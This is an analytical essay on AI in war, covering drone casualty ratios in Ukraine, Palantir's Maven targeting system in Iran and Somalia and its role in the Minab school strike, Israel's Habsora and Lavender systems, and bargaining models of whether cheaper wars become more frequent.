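Deaths appear to make up a growing share of Russian casualties. Gwara Media's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian military casualties is now 8:1* (2026) reports that Zelenskyy, citing intelligence, put the share at 62 percent in March. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* reports that senior Ukrainian commanders speak of up to 70 percent, but acknowledges that no official statistics exist. CSIS's totals imply the same shift. Deaths made up about 25 percent of Russian casualties up to December 2025, but about 125,000 of the next 200,000, or 62.5 percent.

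CSIS may have relied on the intelligence that Zelenskyy cited, so that agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Late paperwork could also make the fighting in 2026 look deadlier than it was. Meduza reports that by December 2025 Russian units had filed around 90,000 lawsuits to have missing soldiers declared dead, so a soldier who died in 2024 may not enter the records until 2026.

Ukraine's drone forces have reported a much lower share. On their record day in early November 2026, they counted 806 soldiers hit, 295 of them (37 percent) killed. For the true share to reach 62 percent, about 205 of the 511 wounded, or 40 percent, would have had to die later. That is possible in the kill zone, where a wounded man may lie for hours because drones also target anyone who comes for him, and a second drone may find him before help arrives.

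If this explanation is right, much of the rise in deaths comes from the number of drones overhead and the distance to a surgeon. Software that steers a drone into its target does little to increase either. The rise also makes the two armies harder to compare, because Russian drones obstruct Ukrainian evacuations in the same way. Researchers who use deaths to estimate total casualties need a separate killed-to-wounded ratio for each army and each period, but so far they have only officials' statements.

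### Attack, defence and Starlink

Loss ratios in this war varied widely before AI-guided drones were common. The 2025 CSIS study tracked the quarterly ratio of Russian to Ukrainian fighting vehicles lost, using losses that the open-source group Oryx had confirmed from photographs and video. The ratio was just under 4 to 1 when Russia invaded. It fell to around 2 to 1 in autumn 2022, when Ukraine attacked at Kharkiv and Kherson, and dipped again during Ukraine's offensive of summer 2023. It rose to nearly 5 to 1 when Russia attacked Avdiivka in late 2023 and early 2024.

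The attacking side lost relatively more, and this alone could change the loss ratio by a factor of about two and a half. By May 2025 the ratio was back to about 2 to 1, although both armies had far more drones than at Avdiivka, so the increase in drones did not by itself raise the ratio. Vehicle losses are an imperfect guide to casualties, however, because Russia had begun to send more men forward on foot.

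This explanation is weaker for early 2026, because Ukraine also attacked in those months and retook about 400 square kilometres in the south by mid-March. According to CSIS, Russia lost more ground than it gained in both April and May. If attackers lose more soldiers, Ukraine's counterattacks should have lowered the loss ratio. Either something else, possibly drones, protected Ukrainian troops, or the 8-to-1 estimate is too high.

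One possible explanation for the supposed jump in the ratio is that SpaceX limited Russia's access to its Starlink satellite network in early 2026, just as the jump began. CSIS thinks the loss probably worsened Russia's command problems and helped Ukraine's counterattacks. A unit that cannot report its position or ask for support will lose more men to any weapon. The restriction involved no AI, and Russia might find a substitute for Starlink.

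CSIS also lists Russian failings that long predate 2026, including poor training, corruption, low morale and a willingness to accept heavy casualties. Russian commanders send soldiers forward to draw fire so that others can locate the defenders and attack them with drones, artillery and bombs. Ukraine has prepared for such attacks with successive lines of trenches, mines and anti-tank obstacles. These conditions help explain why Russia has taken more casualties throughout the war, but they would explain a sudden change only if they had also changed suddenly.

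Some scholars doubt that drones have revolutionised war. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue that drones continue an old contest between hiding and finding, and that they work best against opponents who lack good air defences and jamming. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Stephen Biddle argues that losses in Ukraine were within the range seen in the world wars, and that results depended more on how armies used cover, dispersion and depth than on new equipment.

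Both works appeared before short-range attack drones dominated the front, and the first deals mainly with larger aircraft. Their reasoning holds up better than a prediction that drones would matter little. Russia's small groups and Ukraine's deep defences are ways to hide and disperse, and casualties still depend on who has to leave cover. But when drones cause most casualties and keep armies from massing within 20 km of the front, they have changed the tactics that Biddle treats as decisive.

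### What Russia's drones do to Ukrainian troops

The public record is lopsided because Ukraine does not publish a monthly count of its own soldiers hit by Russian drones. Thousands of videos show Russians under attack, but Ukrainian losses have to be pieced together from lists of names and soldiers' accounts. The drone statistics alone do not show Ukraine's total casualties, which CSIS estimates at more than half a million.

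Russia's drones make supply trips and evacuations deadly, and its Rubicon drone unit also attacks Ukrainian drone crews. When Ukraine loses a drone operator, the infantry he was protecting becomes easier to attack.

Drones may also help explain the large number of missing. In January 2026, UALosses listed nearly as many Ukrainians missing as confirmed dead. Some are prisoners whom Russia has not reported, but the bodies of others probably lie where drones would attack a recovery team. If most of the missing are dead, Russia's drones have killed many more Ukrainians than the official figure suggests, and the loss ratio over the whole war is closer to 2 to 1 than to 4 to 1.

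### Separating AI from drones

CSIS attributes the 8-to-1 ratio to a larger campaign in which AI-enabled drones are one part. Its main example is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone that attacks supply roads. According to CSIS, the Hornet costs about $6,000, searches live video for targets by day and night, and tells decoys from real vehicles by their shape, surface and heat. Because it destroys supplies far behind the front, it could reduce Ukrainian casualties without adding many Russian ones. That effect would fit the pattern in CSIS's totals better than the effect of improved FPV drones. But the mass attacks on supply convoys began only in spring, so they can explain at most part of a change that CSIS dates to the first half of the year.

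Ukraine's monthly count of Russian casualties from drones shows no sudden effect of AI. It averaged 1,002 a day between January and June and 1,006 a day between July and September, although AI-guided drones were in wide use by summer. If guidance multiplied hits several times and most drones had it, the count should have risen sharply. Perhaps few drones had the software, or Russia exposed fewer soldiers. Better jamming could also have offset some of the gain.

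A rough calculation shows how uncertain AI's contribution is. It assumes that one attack drone in ten has terminal guidance and that each hit causes the same number of casualties. If guidance raises the hit rate fivefold, as CSIS's higher estimates imply, it accounts for 29 percent of all drone casualties, or about 8,600 of the 30,000 Ukraine records in an average month. If it raises the hit rate only 1.7-fold, as Jajcay's flight records suggest, it accounts for about 7 percent, or 2,000 casualties. Neither the share of guided drones nor the gain in hit rate is public, so the real number could lie outside this range.

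Delta could narrow it if each entry recorded whether a person or software steered the drone on its final approach. The database would also need to include the dates when each brigade received guided drones, and the flights that missed. Crews have little reason to log misses because they earn no points for them.

Researchers would need each brigade's casualties by week and by cause, including artillery and Russian drones, to learn whether AI saves Ukrainian soldiers. They could then compare casualties on stretches of front where Hornets had cut the supply roads with casualties where they had not. Ukraine has good reason to keep such figures secret during the war, because they would show Russia which brigades were weakest.

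## AI-assisted target selection in Iran and Gaza

Software can also help staff officers far from the front decide what to attack. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the company Palantir. Maven does not steer weapons, so any effect it has on who dies comes from increasing the number of targets a force can find and changing how carefully people check them.

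The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026, written for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war). The Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

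### How Maven turns data into a strike

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the process, partly from a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave two weeks into the war. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence, and shows them on a single map.
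2. Computer vision marks possible targets in the images. Planners also draw on the military's database of known sites.
3. A commander asks for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, and the software ranks it by importance.
4. For each target, Maven proposes the unit best placed to attack, the munition and the direction of approach.
5. Officers review the target, and a commander decides whether to strike it.
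6. A ship or aircraft launches the weapon, which may contain no AI at all.
7. Maven reviews reports of the damage and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

Language models mainly changed the ranking and the damage assessment, because they can read written reports and answer a commander's questions about them. Anthropic's model Claude joined Maven in late 2024. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies to replace it.)

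Accounts differ on what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from the New York Times, states that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be right if the model compiled its lists from sites already in the Pentagon's files. Planners can select a building from an old file without fresh evidence of what is there now, which they would need to find a missile launcher that moved last night.

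Officially, people still approve every strike, but they may have very little time to do it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Careful review is still possible at that pace, since 14 officers working around the clock could spend 20 minutes on each target. But the military has to assign those officers, and they have to be willing to reject targets. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it.

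Combining the data may also remove an unplanned check. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems, according to Stanley, and an analyst who compared them could notice when two disagreed about a building. That disagreement may not be visible when the data appears on one screen.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather. The software has probably improved since then. But these rates measure only whether it identifies objects correctly, and a system that always recognised a truck could still direct a missile at one full of farm workers.

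### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, among them Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 8 April the White House put the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. Thirteen American service members were reported killed, but that number may not be final because Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

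Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the opening days of the campaign with earlier air campaigns, using numbers the American and Israeli militaries announced. The table also includes calculated daily averages and the White House's total.

| Campaign | Targets hit | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | about 4,000 | first four days | 1,000 |
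| US alone in Iran, 2026 | over 13,000 | 38 days | 342 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 12,500 | about two months | about 200 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | 52 days | about 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | six months | about 17 |

Airwars concluded that the two militaries had hit more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months. Militaries count targets differently, and one target may take several bombs, so the comparison is approximate. It also covers only the start of the war. Over 38 days, American forces averaged fewer targets a day in Iran than Israel had in the first weeks in Gaza, although Gaza is very close to Israel's air bases.

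Maven played a part in almost all of the strikes, but that does not show how many would have happened without it. Finding more targets with better software increases the tempo of strikes only if aircraft and missiles are idle for lack of targets. That was hardly the case on the first day, because Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reviewed targets before the war began. Israel hit 1,600 targets on the first day in Lebanon, but the number fell to 280 later that week.

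Central Command also ran the campaign in Yemen, where it hit only about 20 targets a day, even though it had publicly acknowledged using Maven for strikes a year earlier and Claude had been part of the system since late 2024. Iran's armed forces are far larger than those of Yemen's Houthi movement, and the United States sent much more firepower against them. According to the US military, the first 24 hours in Iran involved roughly double the firepower of the first 24 hours in Iraq in 2003. The size of the war therefore explains much of the difference between 20 targets a day in Yemen and 342 in Iran.

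The later weeks of the Iran campaign are better evidence that AI sped up targeting. American forces hit about 2,000 targets in the first four days and some 11,000 in the next 34, or about 320 a day. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that before October 2023, Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value in Gaza when it struck 100 to 200 a day. Keeping up 320 a day for five weeks requires a quick way to find new targets, which Maven's fast damage assessment is meant to provide. But Iran has far more military sites than Gaza, and nobody has published how many of the 11,000 targets came from new intelligence rather than old files.

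AI probably did more to raise the campaign's tempo than to keep American losses low. The campaign relied on aircraft and long-range missiles, including Tomahawks, which ships can launch from far outside the range of most Iranian weapons. American forces also destroyed much of Iran's air defence. NATO fought its 1999 campaign over Kosovo without AI and had no combat deaths, though that campaign lasted twice as long.

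Maven could still have saved American lives by speeding up target selection. US officials argue that selecting new targets quickly lets them disable Iran's forces before those forces recover. If planners find a missile launcher 20 minutes sooner, its missile may never reach an American base. To estimate this effect, researchers would need two figures that the Pentagon has not published: the time between each launcher's detection and its destruction, and the number of missiles that similar launchers fired when they survived.

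The fast pace of strikes did not end the war. O'Connor reports that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not show whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had confused striking more targets with winning.

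### The school in Minab

On the first day, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The two-storey school, with boys on the ground floor and girls above, stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the attack from dozens of Iranian and foreign sources. The school had announced that it was closing because war had broken out, but parents had at most half an hour to fetch their children before the strike, and many had not arrived.

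The first missile hit at about 11:16 or 11:20 a.m. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal then moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that part of the building. A teacher who survived said the two missiles hit less than a minute apart. Some reports mention a third missile.

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The prosecutor of Minab County counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child of six months. Early reports gave totals of up to 175. The prosecutor lowered the previous figure of 168, which makes it less likely that Iranian officials were inflating the toll. The names Airwars collected separately largely match the prosecutor's list.

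President Trump at first suggested that Iran might be responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike based on outdated data. As of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

The school had once belonged to the same compound as the base, and the Pentagon's target database still listed it as a naval facility. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. That tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and depends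 heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

Ordinary checks could have caught the mistake. When target data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with recent imagery. A further, optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander should skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The school could also have been found online. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes its website.

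Some people apparently did warn about old data in general. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays a CNN report in which two sources said senior commanders ignored such warnings because they did not want to delay the target lists. If so, the hurry was largely the commanders' own choice, because a school building does not move and planners could have checked it in the weeks before the war.

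### How much of the error was AI's

The Pentagon had still not published its full review in late November. An outside general submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN article that Egypt Independent reprinted, and Central Command then held on to it. The public knows about the review's contents mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September.

Those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. In their account, summarised in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officers used an AI system for work that had taken human analysts hours. The headline, from a partisan newsletter, goes too far because AI is only one of the four causes. The cuts fell partly on the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. Wes Bryant, a former adviser there,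 said nobody had verified what was on the ground, according to an article Newswav reposted as *Old intelligence and AI?*.

Others blame people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, former military officials said the same in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The legal commentary *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and another killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. An even closer precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which also resulted from databases that nobody had updated.

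These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The entry on the school was wrong years before Claude existed, and a planner with paper files could have copied it onto a target list. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. If officers took that recommendation as evidence that somebody had checked the site, AI contributed to the failure even though it did not create the false record. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but automation bias occurs when the person making the final decision accepts the machine's recommendation without questioning it.

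To determine how much AI contributed to the strike, investigators would have to establish whether the same staff, with the same files but without Maven, would have checked the building. A slower process might have given an analyst time to look up recent images. But the building would still have been in the database, so the school might have been put on the list anyway and struck a few days later, after its pupils had gone home. Neither possibility excuses the strike. A United Nations mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

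Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a school or clinic for a person to examine. Such a check can help, but it needs staff to follow up the warnings and information from outside the target database, or it will only confirm the old error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

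### Maven's early use in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. American forces introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. In a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Shabibi compared reported US strikes in Somalia in the two years before the introduction with those in the two years after it.

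Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The earlier 64 strikes killed 25 civilians, or 0.39 per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. That rise is uncertain because the study covers only about nine harmful strikes before Maven and somewhat over thirty after it. With so few, the increase in the share of strikes that were harmful, from one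 in seven to one in five, could easily be due to chance.

The rules also changed during the study. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that commanders had previously needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed before a strike, but now needed only reasonable certainty. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without any new software.

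The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's earlier period mixes strict rules with loose ones. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing only the nine months after March 2017 with the months after December, since the loose rules applied in both, but that would leave very few strikes in the earlier group. They could also look at countries where the rules changed but Maven came later. Neither comparison would show which strikes involved AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

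The death counts are disputed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* puts civilian deaths from 45 American air strikes in 2018 at between two and eight. This is hard to reconcile with Airwars' minimum of 79 for two years, unless most of the deaths came in 2019 or were reported later. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command's own documents listed seven reports of harm in the first half of 2019, with at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. The command did not acknowledge any of these reports at the time.

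The study does undermine the claim that Maven made strikes safer from the start. If strikes rise from 64 to 153, deaths per strike must fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths the same, and in Somalia deaths per strike apparently rose. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent, though Maven's developers had trained them on footage from Somalia and may have got better results there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

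Maven has been publicly linked to particular deaths in two other cases. In one, during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

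The other case followed strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had supported them, and according to Airwars, his statement was the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

In Barisha, the software detected a vehicle, as its makers had intended, but detection alone could not show the commander who was inside. When a system detects more vehicles than people can identify, a force will attack more of the wrong ones unless it raises its standard of proof.

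### Israel's systems in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel became the first to use AI to produce targets on such a scale. Its system Habsora ("the Gospel") recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Airwars cites +972's finding that Habsora let the air force identify targets far faster than before, and that operators reviewed its suggestions very quickly. Before October 2023, air forces rarely announced more than 250 targets in a day, but Israel often announced twice that many in Gaza.

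A second system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 and its partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked.

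The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and said analysts examine each target independently under the law of war. The denial depends partly on what the software is called, because a program that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants can be both a database and a source of suspects. The more important disagreement is about what the analysts did, and outsiders cannot resolve it without the military's logs.

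In December 2024 the New York Times revealed an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even on a low-ranking fighter. Such an order would have led to many civilian deaths whatever system had supplied the names. In Gaza, as in Somalia, commanders relaxed the rules for strikes at about the time AI enlarged the supply of targets, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The changes also reinforce each other, because a permissive rule does more damage when software can name thousands of fighters a year than when analysts can name 50.

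In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. By those figures, at most about one in six of the dead was a fighter Israel could name. Israel disputed the figures, and the database may omit fighters Israel had not identified. But if AI had greatly improved Israel's knowledge of who was a militant, the share would probably be higher.

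Israel also risked ground troops in Gaza, which the United States did not do in its air campaign against Iran. Israel sent in infantry after the bombing, and more than 400 of its soldiers died in the ground offensive over the following two years. Bombing buildings before troops reach them can protect those troops from an ambush, so target selection could have saved Israeli soldiers, though nobody has published an estimate of how many.

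### Whose risk falls and whose rises

Critics see these wars as cases of risk transfer. In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw argued that Western governments fought from the air because they feared losing their own soldiers, and that civilians suffered from the errors this distance caused. AI could extend the pattern by letting a force that faces little danger strike many more places.

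The number of targets appears to matter a great deal. The next table divides early counts of civilian deaths by the number of targets, using the figures in Airwars' comparison. The count for Iran in 2026 comes from HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, and Airwars documented the others. The number of targets in Gaza is based on the assumption that Israel kept up its average rate for a month.

| Campaign | Civilians killed | Targets | Deaths per 100 targets |
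|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, first day, 2024 | at least 271 | 1,600 | 17 |
| Iran, June 2025 | over 200 | 900 | 22 |
| Yemen, 2025 | at least 258 | over 1,000 | about 26 |
| Iran, first days, 2026 | over 1,100 | about 4,000 | about 28 |
| Gaza, first month, 2023 | over 6,000 | about 14,300 | about 42 |

Airwars warns against predicting civilian harm from the number of strikes, because population density, rules and the quality of intelligence matter too. The counts are also incomplete. Still, the rate of civilian deaths per target in Iran in 2026 was close to the rate in Yemen a year earlier, while the daily number of targets was about fifty times as high. If the rate per target stays similar, civilian deaths rise with the pace of strikes. A system that halved the rate of mistakes and tripled the number of strikes would kill one and a half times as many civilians by mistake.

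The risk-transfer argument fits the Minab school strike less well than it fits strikes on targets that move or shoot, such as a missile launcher that may fire within minutes. Checking the school again would have put no American in danger, because the building posed no immediate threat. Skipping that check saved the commanders time. With a launcher, a longer check can get the attacker's own soldiers killed, so a commander who shortens it shifts the risk to whoever lives nearby. A rule that required thorough vetting of fixed sites but allowed faster decisions on launchers would have spared the school with almost no military disadvantage.

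Defenders of the technology reply that better information protects civilians. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven is critical to protecting them in wartime. Its makers can reasonably argue that software doesn't get tired, can compare every target with recent images and could have found the 2019 note in seconds if someone had connected the databases. Crews without AI have also killed civilians through confusion and haste. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

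So far this is mostly a case for what AI could do. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it, so they do not get them. In Lewis's experience, civilians often die because nobody challenges false assumptions, and AI that merely copies existing tasks will repeat those mistakes faster. He thinks assessing the results of strikes matters more than settling whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Maven already reviews damage reports to draw up the next target list. Commanders could use the same reports to learn how many civilians died in strikes based on each kind of recommendation, if the military recorded those deaths and which strikes had used AI.

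Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that states have a duty to know whether they used AI in a strike. If states kept records of this, investigators could compare similar targets that officers approved with and without Maven's recommendation, under the same rules and in places with similar populations. They could also compare strikes that officers had two minutes to review with strikes they had an hour to review, which would show whether the danger comes from the software or the pace.

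## Whether fewer own deaths make leaders readier to use force

The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran and reported 13 deaths among its own forces. A government that expects to fight at so low a price may go to war more readily. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will have this effect. Their argument has four steps:

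1. Deaths among a country's own soldiers make a war unpopular at home, which restrains its leaders.
2. Autonomous weapons take over soldiers' jobs in battle, so fewer of those soldiers die.
3. Leaders then pay a lower political price for attacking, and they start more wars.
4. More wars can do more harm in total, even if each war does less.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They think this is optimistic, but it means their case does not depend on machines making mistakes. Better machines would make the problem worse, because they could replace more soldiers. If each war killed 30 percent fewer civilians, 43 percent more wars would cancel the gain.

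They expect the effect to depend on the opponent. A powerful state that invades a much weaker one would face less anger at home. Between equals, they predict more "low intensity" clashes, some of which could grow into larger wars.

The evidence from Ukraine complicates the second step. People still steer most of the robots that spare soldiers there, and the robots spare fewer soldiers once the enemy has similar machines. But remote control can make war politically easier for leaders just as autonomy can, so the argument applies to any weapon that keeps a side's own soldiers out of the enemy's reach. The first and third steps are harder to establish.

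### War as a failed bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out a standard model of why states fight, which makes the third step exact. Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. Fighting also causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured in the same units as the prize. War is worth p − cA to A on average, so A prefers war to any smaller share. B prefers war to any deal that gives A more than p + cB. Both sides prefer any deal between these limits to war.

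Suppose A holds half of a territory worth 1 and has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. If A's losses in the war would equal 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to A, so A is better off keeping its half. If machines cut those losses to 0.05, war is worth 0.55 and A prefers it to the status quo, even though its ambitions and its chance of winning haven't changed.

War still need not follow. If each side loses 0.2 by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8. If each loses only 0.05, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. B can expect only 0.35 from a war, so it would do better to let A have 0.6 and keep 0.4. Such a deal exists as long as fighting destroys some of the value that the two sides could have shared. Smaller losses from fighting may therefore lead threatened states to make concessions, which a count of wars would miss.

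Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders nevertheless fail to reach a deal. They may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Or they may hold secrets about their strength and have reasons to bluff, so that they disagree about who would win. The second problem becomes more dangerous as costs fall. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.55:

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Is there a deal? |
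|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |

The two sides can reach a deal only if their estimates of p differ by less than the sum of their costs. The machines cut that sum from 0.4 to 0.1, so a difference between 0.1 and 0.4, which once left room for a deal, can now lead to war.

New weapons make such disagreements likely. Few people outside the armies that use AI-guided drones know how often the drones hit their targets, and an army that proved its hit rate to a rival might help the rival defeat them. Fearon adds that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions about what a new technology will do in battle, though he attributes this to the limits of human reasoning and does not consider it fully rational disagreement.

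In this model, the cost of war includes money, equipment and damage at home as well as casualties. If deaths make up half of A's cost of 0.2 and machines prevent 80 percent of them, the cost falls to 0.12. War is then worth 0.48 to A, still less than the half it holds. The cost would fall to 0.05 only if deaths made up nearly all of the original 0.2.

If weapons spare A's soldiers while killing more of B's, so that A's expected losses from war fall by 0.15 and B's rise by the same amount, the range of deals stays as wide as before but moves up, to between 0.55 and 0.95. A can demand more, and B has more reason to give way, so a one-sided advantage favours coercion. The range narrows most if both sides can spare their own people, though it would not narrow if both sides' machines also killed so much faster that total casualties stayed the same.

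Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears all the losses of war. He leaves out cases where leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he considers such cases very important in practice. These cases are central to the argument about autonomous weapons, because a soldier's death restrains a leader only to the extent that someone holds the leader accountable for it.

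### Whether the public punishes losses

Research on American opinion gives some support to the first step. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) review this work in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, beginning with John Mueller's study of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Mueller found that support fell steeply after the first losses and more slowly as casualties mounted. One possible reason is that people with weak convictions stopped supporting the war early, leaving supporters who would tolerate more casualties.

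If the first deaths cause most of the loss in public support, a technology that reduces casualties from 10,000 to 5,000 may change opinion less than one that reduces them from 100 to none. A leader planning a small strike would then gain more politically from using machines than a leader planning an invasion.

Other researchers think the public is less sensitive to casualties. Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005), in *Success Matters*, analysed polls on the Iraq war and found that rising casualties did not always reduce support. People's tolerance depended on whether they thought the war was right and, above all, whether they expected it to succeed. On this view, a leader who wants to use machines must persuade voters that the machines will win, not only that few soldiers will die.

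Somalia shows how easily people can overstate the effect of casualties on public support for a war. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by James Burk which found that support had dropped before the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which eighteen American soldiers died. The United States withdrew after the battle, and many commentators concluded that Americans would not accept losses. Burk also found that Americans became more willing to fight after the bombing of a Marine barracks in Lebanon.

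Most of these studies follow opinion during a war, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues address the decision to start one. That decision is harder to study, because a war that never happened has no casualty figures to compare with polls. In Kosovo, one of the better-documented cases, fear of casualties kept NATO's leaders from invading but not from bombing. It is unknown whether they would have sent troops or done nothing if they had lacked a safe way to bomb.

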